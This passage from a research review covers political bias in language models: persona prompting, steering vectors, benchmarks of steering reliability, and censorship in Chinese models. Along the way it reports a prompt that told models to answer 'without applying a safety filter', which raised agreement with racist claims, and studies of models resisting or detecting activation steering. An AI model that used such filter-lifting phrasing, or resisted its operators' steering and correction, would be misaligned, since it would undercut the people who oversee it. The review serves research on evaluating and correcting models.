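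Bućan and colleagues then calculated how much the persona and the choice of model each contributed to the variation in scores. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Differences in how the models responded to the same persona accounted for another 8% and 5%.

The persona's share of the variation is large partly because the researchers wrote the personas to be far apart, as they acknowledge. Suppose that model A scores 90 under a left-wing persona and 10 under a right-wing one, while model B scores 86 and 6. The overall average is 48. The persona averages are 88 and 8, each 40 points from the overall average, and the model averages are 50 and 46, each 2 points from it. Variance uses squared distances, so the persona's share is 1,600 out of 1,604, or 99.8%. With milder personas,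 A might score 52 and 48, and B 48 and 44. The models still differ by 4 points, but the choice of model now accounts for half of the variation.

Bućan and colleagues argue that their design did not guarantee the model a small share of the variation, since a model whose answers did not change with the persona would have raised that share. However, the example shows that extreme personas also shrink it. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that kept the persona fixed and changed the wording of the questionnaire, and in that audit the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The choice of model may therefore still matter a great deal to a deployer who uses a mild political prompt or none.

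Their main measure of movement, dispersion, does not have this problem. It is the average distance between a model's default position and its position under each of the 12 personas:

D = average of √((e′ − e)² + (s′ − s)²)

Here e and s are the default economic and society scores, and e′ and s′ are the scores under a persona. If a persona moves a model from (70, 70) to (40, 30), the differences are 30 and 40, so the distance is 50 points.

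The table gives each model's dispersion. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which Bućan and colleagues asked for combined positions, such as left-wing and authoritarian. They joined the four positions that each model reached and measured the enclosed area as a share of all possible combinations of economic and government scores.

| Model | Open weights | Dispersion (points) | Area reached with combined personas |
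|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 33.3 | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | No | 33.3 | 38.7% |
| GPT-5 | No | 31.4 | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 29.2 | 15.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | No | 28.8 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No | 26.5 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | Yes | 24.0 | 14.5% |

The order is rough because the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap. The two open-weight models came first and last, so openness does not predict how far a prompt can move a model. Bućan and colleagues suggest that state censorship may narrow DeepSeek's range, but they did not test this. Dispersion also depends on how often a model takes sides by default. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview answered "neutral" to 82% of the statements, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so Qwen had more room to move.

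DeepSeek was also given a nonpolitical persona about as long as the radical ones, to check that the content of the prompts caused the movement. This persona moved the model by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four radical personas.

### Distance moved and distance from the target

Several earlier studies concluded that models are easier to push to the right than to the left, but the results for the radical personas depend on the measure. The economic-right persona moved the models further, by 52.0 points on average compared with 37.8 for the economic-left persona. However, the economic-left persona brought them closer to its target, leaving them 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the economic-right persona.

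Because most models start on the left, a right-wing prompt can move a model further even when a left-wing prompt brings it closer to the prompt's target. For example, a model might start at 65 on an axis where 100 is the far left and 0 is the far right. A left-wing prompt that moves it to 92 shifts it 27 points and leaves it 8 points from the target. A right-wing prompt that moves it to 11 shifts it 54 points but leaves it 11 points from the target. Bućan and colleagues call the distance moved displacement and the closeness to the target proximity, and recommend that audits report both.

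This starting position, to which they attribute the apparent asymmetry, explains only part of it. On the government axis, where 100 is the most libertarian, the models started at about 56 on average. The radical authoritarian persona moved them down by 50 of the 56 points available (89%), while the radical libertarian persona moved them up by 29 of the 44 available (67%).

More extreme prompts do not always produce more extreme answers either. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the revolutionary persona than under the middle version. They gave the neutral answer to under 2% of the statements, compared with 38% by default, so a return to neutral answers does not explain the shift. Safety training may limit how far a model will go. The questionnaire could also be responsible. For example, a revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might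 disagree with a statement in favour of regulating them, and the questionnaire would score this as a step to the right. Bućan and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they saw only the answers.

### Small and large open-weight models

How far a model's political answers can be moved depends more on its size than on its openness. Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass Test and asked them to answer as 200,000 short personas, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Most of the answers stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the larger models covered more of the compass. Coverage rose from 35% in Llama-3.1-8B to 49% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 14% in Qwen2.5-7B to 37% in Qwen2.5-72B.

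They then added an explicit political label to each persona. "Right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. "Left-libertarian" worked on the social axis, but on the economic axis it moved only the three larger models and one of the four smaller ones as intended. The other three moved right. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.8 points to the right under this label, further than the 1.6 points it moved under the right-authoritarian one.

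Debevc and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Gemma 3 12B had a default economic score of −2.7. A laissez-faire persona moved the score to 6.9 and a Marxist one moved it to −7.4, so prompts alone covered most of the scale. Gemma 3 1B barely moved under any persona. Describing the persona in several sentences instead of a short label moved the larger models further, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Only three of the eight models were that small, so the threshold is approximate.

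This is inconvenient for deployers, because small models are the easiest to run on their own hardware. Larger models' positions generally changed less when Bernardelle and colleagues reordered the answer options, but size did not help when they rephrased the prompt.

Early research found prompts less effective. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 American survey questions with those of real respondents. According to Bućan and colleagues' summary, models trained on human feedback matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated and high-income people disproportionately well. Telling a model to answer as a member of another group did little to correct this.

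Since then, models have become much more responsive to political instructions. The 2023 test was also harder in one respect, because it compared a model's answers with those of an actual population. Bućan and colleagues checked whether models moved in the requested direction, but not whether an economic-right persona answered as right-wing voters do. A council that wanted a chatbot to reflect its residents' views would still need to compare the chatbot's answers with a survey of those residents.

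### What else a political prompt changes

A prompt can shift a model's answers on topics the prompt doesn't mention. In the test with combined personas, Bućan and colleagues specified positions on economics and government but did not mention traditional or progressive values. Each model's society score still varied by between 32 and 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. Every model became traditional under the authoritarian-right persona and stayed progressive under the other three.

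A model's positions on different political axes seem to be linked. The models came closer to familiar combinations, such as left-wing and progressive, than to less familiar ones, such as left-wing and traditional. Under the radical authoritarian persona, all seven models, each trained by a different organisation, moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the statements. Part of the link between axes may come from the questionnaire, because some of its statements count towards more than one axis.

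The same difficulty appeared in open-weight models. When Debevc and colleagues asked for an authoritarian-left persona, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, averaged over the seven models above 1 billion parameters, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, slightly below chance. The models seldom refused. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" by arguing for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime, which is a coherent left-wing answer but not an authoritarian one.

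A persona description can shift a model's political answers without mentioning politics. In tests by Bernardelle and colleagues, personas connected with business gave more right-wing economic answers than the model's average persona, and personas connected with history gave more left-wing ones. Some descriptions contained political clues, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so occupation alone may not explain the difference. Still, a deployer who tells a chatbot to act as a business adviser should check whether its answers on taxation have changed.

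Instructions meant to make a model more candid also risk making it more agreeable in general, which apparently happened with one prompt variant used by Debevc and colleagues. It told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In free-text chat without a persona, agreement rose by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale for a statement of racial superiority, and by 1.2 steps for both the claim that one-party states are more efficient and a statement about astrology. These were the largest changes among many comparisons, so the exact sizes may not hold up in a new test.

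Political personas had less effect on practical tasks. Debevc and colleagues also asked the models to detect hate speech. The political persona and its wording each typically changed the estimated probability that a text was hateful by 0.02 to 0.14. A persona that moves a model several points on the compass may change its moderation only modestly. Bućan and colleagues could not detect effects of this kind because their questionnaire covered only political opinions. They cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found that recent models are less steerable than they appear because requested changes bring unrequested ones.

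### Political steering vectors

A deployer who has the weights can also search for a political direction inside the model. Gurgurov and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from that head's output. The best one was right 90% of the time. They kept the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers and calculated a difference of means for each, scaled to length 1. During generation, the software changed each selected head's output as follows:

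h' = h + ασv

Here v is the political direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. Without σ, the same α would be a large push for some heads and a negligible one for others. The main results used α = 25, a very strong intervention that moves each selected head's output by 25 standard deviations.

In English, steering moved the answers in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings of the request. Directions derived from English texts also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. However, in some languages the models often stopped giving usable answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered Turkish answers in the liberal direction, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 per 62-statement test. In Romanian, steering in the conservative direction raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. English and Slovenian lost fewer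 than two answers at this strength. Because about half the Turkish answers were missing, the resulting compass position is weak evidence that the political direction carries over between languages.

Gurgurov and colleagues moved a model towards one side, whereas Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to bring models closer to neutral. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral and DeepSeek families. They turned the statements of the Political Compass Test into pairs with opposite political positions, and trained a classifier at each of five layers to separate the activations for the two sides. Each classifier's weights served as the steering vector for its layer. They also combined the five vectors into one, giving more weight to the layers where the two sides were easier to separate, and added the result at all five layers.

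On English prompts, the combined vector cut the measured social bias by about 50% but the economic bias by less than 5%. Single-layer vectors showed the opposite pattern, with a reduction of up to 30% on economics and under 5% on social questions. It is hard to know what these figures mean, because they rest mainly on counts of keywords. On social questions, the score is

bias = (p − c) / (p + c)

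where p is the number of words from a progressive list, such as "equality", "rights" and "justice", and c is the number from a conservative list, such as "traditional", "moral" and "stability". The sentence "Criminals have too many rights" contains one progressive keyword and no conservative ones, so it gets a score of 1, the most progressive possible. An answer with no listed words scores zero and counts as perfectly unbiased. Steering that made the text vaguer, or changed the subject, would look like a success.

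The reduction in bias is the absolute score before steering minus the absolute score afterwards. A change from 0.8 on the progressive side to 0.3 on the conservative side therefore counts as an improvement of 0.5, although the model has switched sides. A separate quality score measured length, varied vocabulary and grammatical sentences, so it would not detect a change in meaning. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keywords can miss subtle bias and that the method needs human evaluation.

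They also used a classifier to judge how strongly the answers in Urdu agreed or disagreed with each statement. Mistral's economic score went from 2.5 to 0.0 and its social score from 1.2 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score went from −1.0 to 0.0 and its social score from −1.2 to 0.2. This is better evidence than the keyword counts, but an average of zero can come from strong opinions on opposite sides cancelling out. The test statements also came from the same questionnaire as the steering vectors.

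A follow-up, *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026), measured political answers in 33 languages and tested, on two models from the same families, a correction that accounts for differences between languages. The activations for "economic freedom" in Urdu and in English may point in different directions, so a vector from one language can shift answers in the wrong direction in another. The correction first rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones, then calculates one shared vector that points towards neutral answers.

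It also adjusts the steering strength at every token:

γ = γ_max (1 − u)

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when every option is equally likely. With two options at 50% each, u is 1 and the software does not steer at all. With options at 90% and 10%, u is 0.47 and it steers at 53% of full strength. The aim is to correct confident partisan answers and leave balanced ones alone. Yet a model can be just as confident about a date or a verb ending as about a slogan, and this rule would push equally hard on all of them. FairSteer at least tries to detect bias before it steers.

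The follow-up reports less political leaning in both models without much loss of fluency. DeepSeek responded more strongly, while Mistral's results varied more between languages. A classifier again scored the answers, multiplying its confidence in the most likely label by 10 for a strong opinion or 5 for a moderate one. An answer it labels "agree" with 90% confidence scores 4.5, and one with 60% confidence scores 3.0, so vaguer text would look less biased, as with the keyword counts.

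### Balanced answers in open conversation

In persona tests, a model plays a partisan and chooses a label, but most deployers want a chatbot that can explain a dispute, such as one about rent control, fairly to people on either side. Even if a model can imitate both a Marxist and a free-market economist, its ordinary answers may still favour one of those positions. Forced choices also hide any hedging or mixed views, and Bućan and colleagues accept that their format may exaggerate how far the models moved.

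An English-only test by Debevc and colleagues partly addresses this objection. The models wrote a free-text answer first, then chose the label that fitted it best. Where the text stated a clear position, the label matched it 95% of the time, so the labels usually reflect what a model writes. But writing first may change the answer. When the Qwen models also reasoned at length, their positions were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when they chose a label directly. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model were comparable. Gurgurov and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Röttger and colleagues (2024), in which open-ended answers from Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 were further right than their multiple-choice answers.

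A centrist persona, the closest Debevc and colleagues came to testing a request for neutrality, made answers milder but largely left them on the same side. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of the economic statements and 57% of the social ones. With the centrist persona, those shares fell to 21% and 26%. But the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of its social answers that leaned libertarian rose from 70% to 71%.

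This is partly because the questionnaire has no neutral option, so even a committed centrist must take a side on every statement. "Answer as a centrist" also differs from the instruction "present both sides fairly". None of the persona studies tested the second instruction in open conversation, so they cannot show whether it works.

A better test would use requests that people actually make. Bernardelle and colleagues cite IssueBench (Röttger and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on requests for help with writing about political issues. It finds persistent biases that vary from issue to issue, which an average over all issues could hide. Bućan and colleagues mention an evaluation by Anthropic (2025) that compares a model's responses to paired prompts. A deployer could do the same with an open-weight model by requesting the best case for rent control and the best case against it, with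 and without the neutrality instruction. People from both sides could then judge whether the two essays are equally accurate and persuasive, and whether the model refuses one request, or adds warnings to its answer, more often than the other.

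## How steering vectors perform when conditions change

Steering vectors often lose part of their effect when the question, the prompt or the model changes, and on some inputs they shift the model's output in the wrong direction even under the original conditions. Tuning a vector for one narrow task helps considerably, but the vector still weakens the model's other abilities.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

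Much of the doubt about steering vectors began with Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 40 sets of questions, most about a single behaviour or personality trait. Each question offered two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour.

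They measured the model's leaning by the difference between the logits of the two answers:

m = z(wanted) − z(unwanted)

They recorded m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the steerability. Suppose that m is −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 on one question at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The steerability is 1.5, so the vector works as intended. On another question, m is 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, which gives a steerability of −0.7. The average steerability is 0.4, which is positive even though the vector moves one of the two questions the wrong way. In several of the datasets, almost half of the questions had negative steerability.

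The answer format caused some of this variation. Although Tan and colleagues shuffled the answer letters, many vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse, depending on the dataset. "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. Format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues then kept each vector the same but added an instruction to the prompt, either encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Behaviours that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two conditions for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But on average the vectors had less effect under the new prompts, and for several behaviours they transferred badly. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is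 a difficulty for bias correction, because a deployer usually wants the model to do something it does not normally do.

### Why some behaviours steer badly

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the examples used to build the vectors. They tested CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of the same kind. About a third of the answers moved away from the target behaviour, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

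Each pair of examples gives its own activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of them. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

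Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it, so a vector along this average suits both. If a third pair gives the difference (−4, −3), the average becomes (1, 1.33), and the three cosine similarities are 0.96, 1.00 and −0.96. The new vector is about a third as long as the old one because the differences partly cancel, and it pushes the third example in the wrong direction.

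Braun and colleagues found this pattern in the real datasets. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and it worked badly when they were scattered.

Clearer separation between the two classes of examples also predicted better steering. Braun and colleagues projected each activation onto the line through the two class averages, scaled so that the averages fell at 1 and −1. The activations clustered tightly around these points for behaviours where steering worked well, but the classes overlapped where it worked badly, so the same position could belong to an example with or without the behaviour. A deployer can run both checks on the training examples before steering the model.

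Collecting more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped. The vectors varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 examples, but they were almost identical between samples of 200 to 500 (a cosine similarity above 0.99), and the main experiments already used 250. Changing the wording of the examples changed the vectors but made little difference to performance. Across seven prompt formats, cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

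In his thesis, Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest this could happen when what we call one behaviour is several separate behaviours inside the model. "Political slant" is a plausible example, since it covers opinions on tax, religion and punishment. Race and gender may have more consistent directions. That would fit the hiring experiment, where the edit still worked on CVs although its directions came from other texts. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the geometry of political slant with that of race and gender.

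### FaithSteer-BENCH

Tan and colleagues varied the steering strength for every question, but a deployer normally has to choose one strength and keep it. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a stress test around this constraint in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They tested four ways of finding a vector on eight behaviour datasets, which covered power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and refusal. They used six models: Llama-2-7B, its chat version, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

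Ding and colleagues tested four methods: CAA; a version of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) that takes its direction from a trained classifier; and two methods based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. For each method and model, they chose the strength that gave the best control on a separate set of questions, then kept it fixed for three pass-or-fail tests, which they call gates. The main measure is the target probability, the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the intended behaviour.

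| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | A target probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's; accuracy at least 5 points higher; little variation between inputs |
| Retained ability | Accuracy on general tests no more than 2 points lower |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the steered target probability remaining under the worst change of prompt |

On the hallucination questions, CAA raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's target probability from 0.59 to 0.78. Ding and colleagues then added a prompt in which they told the model that an independent AI governance body was evaluating steering vectors, and asked for its genuine reasoning. The target probability fell to 0.67, a loss of more than half the gain if the prompt would have left the unsteered model at 0.59. Changing the answer labels from letters to numbers lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.72. ITI initially raised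 it to 0.83, but it fell to 0.68 under both changes.

The fall from 0.78 to 0.67 would have passed the robustness gate, because 0.67 is 86% of 0.78. The gate compares the steered probabilities before and after conditions change, without reference to the unsteered starting point. A useless vector that left every answer at 0.5 would keep 100% of its target probability and pass.

The loss of general ability depended heavily on the steering method. The chosen strength was 1 for CAA and usually 20 for the other methods. Averaged over the eight behaviours, CAA changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on four general tests by no more than a point. ITI lowered its reading-comprehension score by about 10 points and its MMLU score by 5. One PCA method lowered those two scores by 20 and 14 points. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat lost far less. Under the same PCA method, its reading-comprehension score fell by 4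 points and its MMLU score did not fall.

PCA also moved Llama-2-7B-Chat the wrong way on the hallucination questions, from 0.59 to 0.36. Ding and colleagues chose a single steering strength for all eight behaviours, so a setting that suited the others may have harmed this one.

Ding and colleagues ran the full three-gate comparison on the refusal questions, testing CAA and ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate. CAA passed the ability gate on every model and ITI on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

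These verdicts are harsher than the underlying numbers. Ding and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting development data, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 0.65 on refusal, had to reach 0.80 to pass the control gate. CAA raised it to 0.77. In all eight combinations, the most damaging prompt change was writing the question in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It left the probability of the target answer between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing would produce. Small models may be unable to read Base64, in which case this result is weak evidence about steering. Gemma-7B passed partly because steering had brought it only to 0.58, so its probability had less room to fall. Under the role prompt and the changed answer labels, all eight combinations kept at least 92% of their target probability.

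FaithSteer-BENCH therefore gives good evidence that a fixed vector's effect depends on the prompt, but much weaker evidence about how often a deployed vector would fail. Its models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Its multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a steered model would write a balanced paragraph or contradict itself within one.

### Results that do not transfer between models

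Deployers will often want to use a technique on a different model from the one it succeeded on. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested how well this works on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied DoLa, a decoding method intended to make answers more factual, and two kinds of vector that compress worked examples into an activation.

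DoLa compares the next-token probabilities after the final layer with those the model would have produced at an earlier layer:

score = log(q_final / q_early)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore scores higher than one that rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the second ends up more probable. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers, so a late rise suggests the token is factually correct.

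The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain there: the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 26% to 32%. But Llama 3 8B stayed at 32%, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%, even after the researchers had searched for the best settings. They also examined the layers of several models and found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so DoLa's comparison with an early layer can do little to distinguish them. The effects of the two vector methods also varied greatly between models, and several model families did not improve at all.

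Tan and colleagues had found more agreement between models. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But they compared only two models and selected a suitable layer for each.

### Steering compared with prompting

The reliability of steering also has to be compared with that of prompting, the alternative for most deployers. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. According to Da Silva and colleagues, it showed that sparse autoencoders were less effective for steering than simple methods such as prompting. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, and researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable concept.

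AxBench's overall score combines how clearly an answer expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F), each from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. Strong steering that produces nonsense therefore scores zero. The score does not measure general knowledge, reasoning or safety.

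*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. For each method with an adjustable strength, it traced how side effects grew as the target concept became more prominent. Some activation methods made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but all of those had more side effects overall.

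The table shows four of the methods on the smaller model. Prompting uses an instruction written by another language model. Difference of means is the basic steering vector, and LoRA is fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A-PSR trains its steering directions and adjusts the steering strength at each token. The first figure in each pair is for English requests, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish requests.

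| Method | Gain in concept score (0–2 scale) | Loss of relevance (0–2 scale) | Loss of fluency (0–2 scale) | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

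With the basic vector, the model expressed the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but its answers became much less relevant and fluent. A deployer who measured only the intended change would have missed this. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar problem when political steering made many Turkish answers unusable.

The comparison with prompting is limited evidence about bias. The task was to make an answer express a concept from a list of features found inside Gemma models, and instruction-following models do this well when asked. Removing an unwanted preference is a different task, and prompts often failed at it in the hiring experiment. The overall score for side effects also gives equal weight to eleven measures, some of which a particular deployer may not care about. Individual activation methods did better than prompting on a few of the eleven.

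### Tuning a vector for one task

Supporters of steering can reply that many of these tests use crude vectors and unsuitable strengths. A deployer can tune steering for a particular task. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength (2026)* reports that people currently choose the strength by trial and error, and that steering has no effect when it is too weak and harms performance when it is too strong.

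The same number can also mean very different things in different places. Adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 50 is a 10% change, but adding it to one of length 10 is a 50% change. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that activation lengths vary considerably between layers and model families, and so defines strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

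h' = h + α|h|v

where v has length 1. At α = 0.1, the vector adds 10% of the activation's length at any layer of any model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the best test of the reply. Raj tuned CAA separately for seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then the strength that moved the answers furthest without lowering scores on any of three general tests by more than a set limit. He used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and measured each drop at the pessimistic end of its margin of error. He then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions. Seven behaviours, four models and two steering directions gave 56 cases at each limit.

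The intended effect was almost as large on new questions as on those used for tuning, with average changes in target probability of 0.124 and 0.125 respectively. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

Steering preserved ability less reliably. Under the 1-point limit on lost ability, no strength was acceptable in 32 of the 56 cases, so Raj left those models unsteered. Of the other 24, only 9 (37.5%) passed the checks for both behaviour and ability on new questions. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed (72.7%), and under the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). Raj notes that the 1-point result may partly reflect statistical uncertainty, since a small sample can fail that limit even when the model has lost no ability.

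Staying within the limit on three tests did not protect abilities those tests did not measure. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though that test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline grew with the strength of the steering.

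Written answers were a harder test than multiple choice. Another language model rated them from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without being told which came from steered models. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the vector meant to reduce invented facts appeared to increase them slightly. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the same hallucination vectors moved answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases.

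Tuning therefore resolves much of the objection for a task with a fixed format, such as a yes-or-no screening decision, if the deployer also checks the abilities the task requires. It helps much less with a chatbot that writes freely. Better vectors also help, since Yang and colleagues found that trained methods generally balanced effect and side effects better than simple averages did. But A-PSR needed more examples than the basic vector to approach its full effect, and it still had more side effects than a prompt.

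Deployers also have to find the right settings again for each model. The layers that worked best for Raj were near the middle of the two Llama models and Mistral, but about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. None of the models tested by Raj, Ding and colleagues, or Yang and colleagues had more than 13 billion parameters. Raj warns that larger models, and models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, may behave differently.

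### Adapting the strength to each input

FairSteer steers only when it detects bias, and other methods also adapt steering to each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reviews several of these, including CAST and MERA. CAST steers only when the activations resemble a chosen pattern. MERA trains a classifier to separate wanted from unwanted activations, and steers more strongly the further an activation lies on the unwanted side of the classifier's boundary.

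*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts the strength of steering in two ways. The software steers less when the activation already points in the desired direction. It also steers less when the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the vector, and stops when the prompt is far enough from them. The second adjustment addresses the problem Tan and colleagues found with changed prompts, because it avoids applying a vector where there is no evidence that it works.

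When the software stops steering on an unfamiliar prompt, though, the model returns to its developer's default, including the bias. A recruiter who rewrote a job description could lose the correction without any visible sign. The deployer would need to log how often the software stopped steering, and test those cases separately.

Adaptive strength has not removed the trade-off so far, as the side effects of A-PSR show.

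### Models that notice or resist steering

A model might also counteract the vector while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the task they had been given. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still active. Smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families did this less often. Prompts and fine-tuning could make this self-correction more common.

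At that rate, resistance is a small problem for a deployer. The experiment also pushed models off topic, whereas a bias correction should keep the answer on topic, so the model may have less to correct. But developers could train future models to resist malicious steering. This would also make fairness corrections harder because, as McKenzie and colleagues warn, a model cannot distinguish malicious steering from helpful steering.

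It is less clear whether models can report that someone has steered them. Lindsey (2025), as described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), added a vector for a concept and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both closed models, detected the injection about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Fine-tuning can raise detection in other models to as much as 95.5%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its activations contained signs of it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

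Other researchers dispute that such answers show awareness of steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) put the same question to Llama-3.1-8B, along with control questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Steering made "yes" more likely on these too, and this general shift explained the whole apparent effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise found no evidence that models' reports track changes to their activations. The low rate of false alarms in the Claude and Qwen experiments does not rule out such a shift, because it was measured in unsteered models, where steering could not have caused a "yes".

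Anyone who tests a bias correction with yes-or-no questions can use the same control. If a vector makes a hiring model answer "Yes" for more applicants from one group, the tester should check whether the model also answers "Yes" more often to questions unrelated to hiring.

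## Recovering facts that Chinese open-weight models are trained to withhold

State censorship is easier to measure than political slant because researchers can check the answers against facts. They have recovered many of the facts that Chinese open-weight models leave out, sometimes just by adding text to the prompt, but no technique has completely stopped the models from making false statements.

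### How much the models withhold by default

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. The researchers wrote the questions in Chinese in June 2023 and asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

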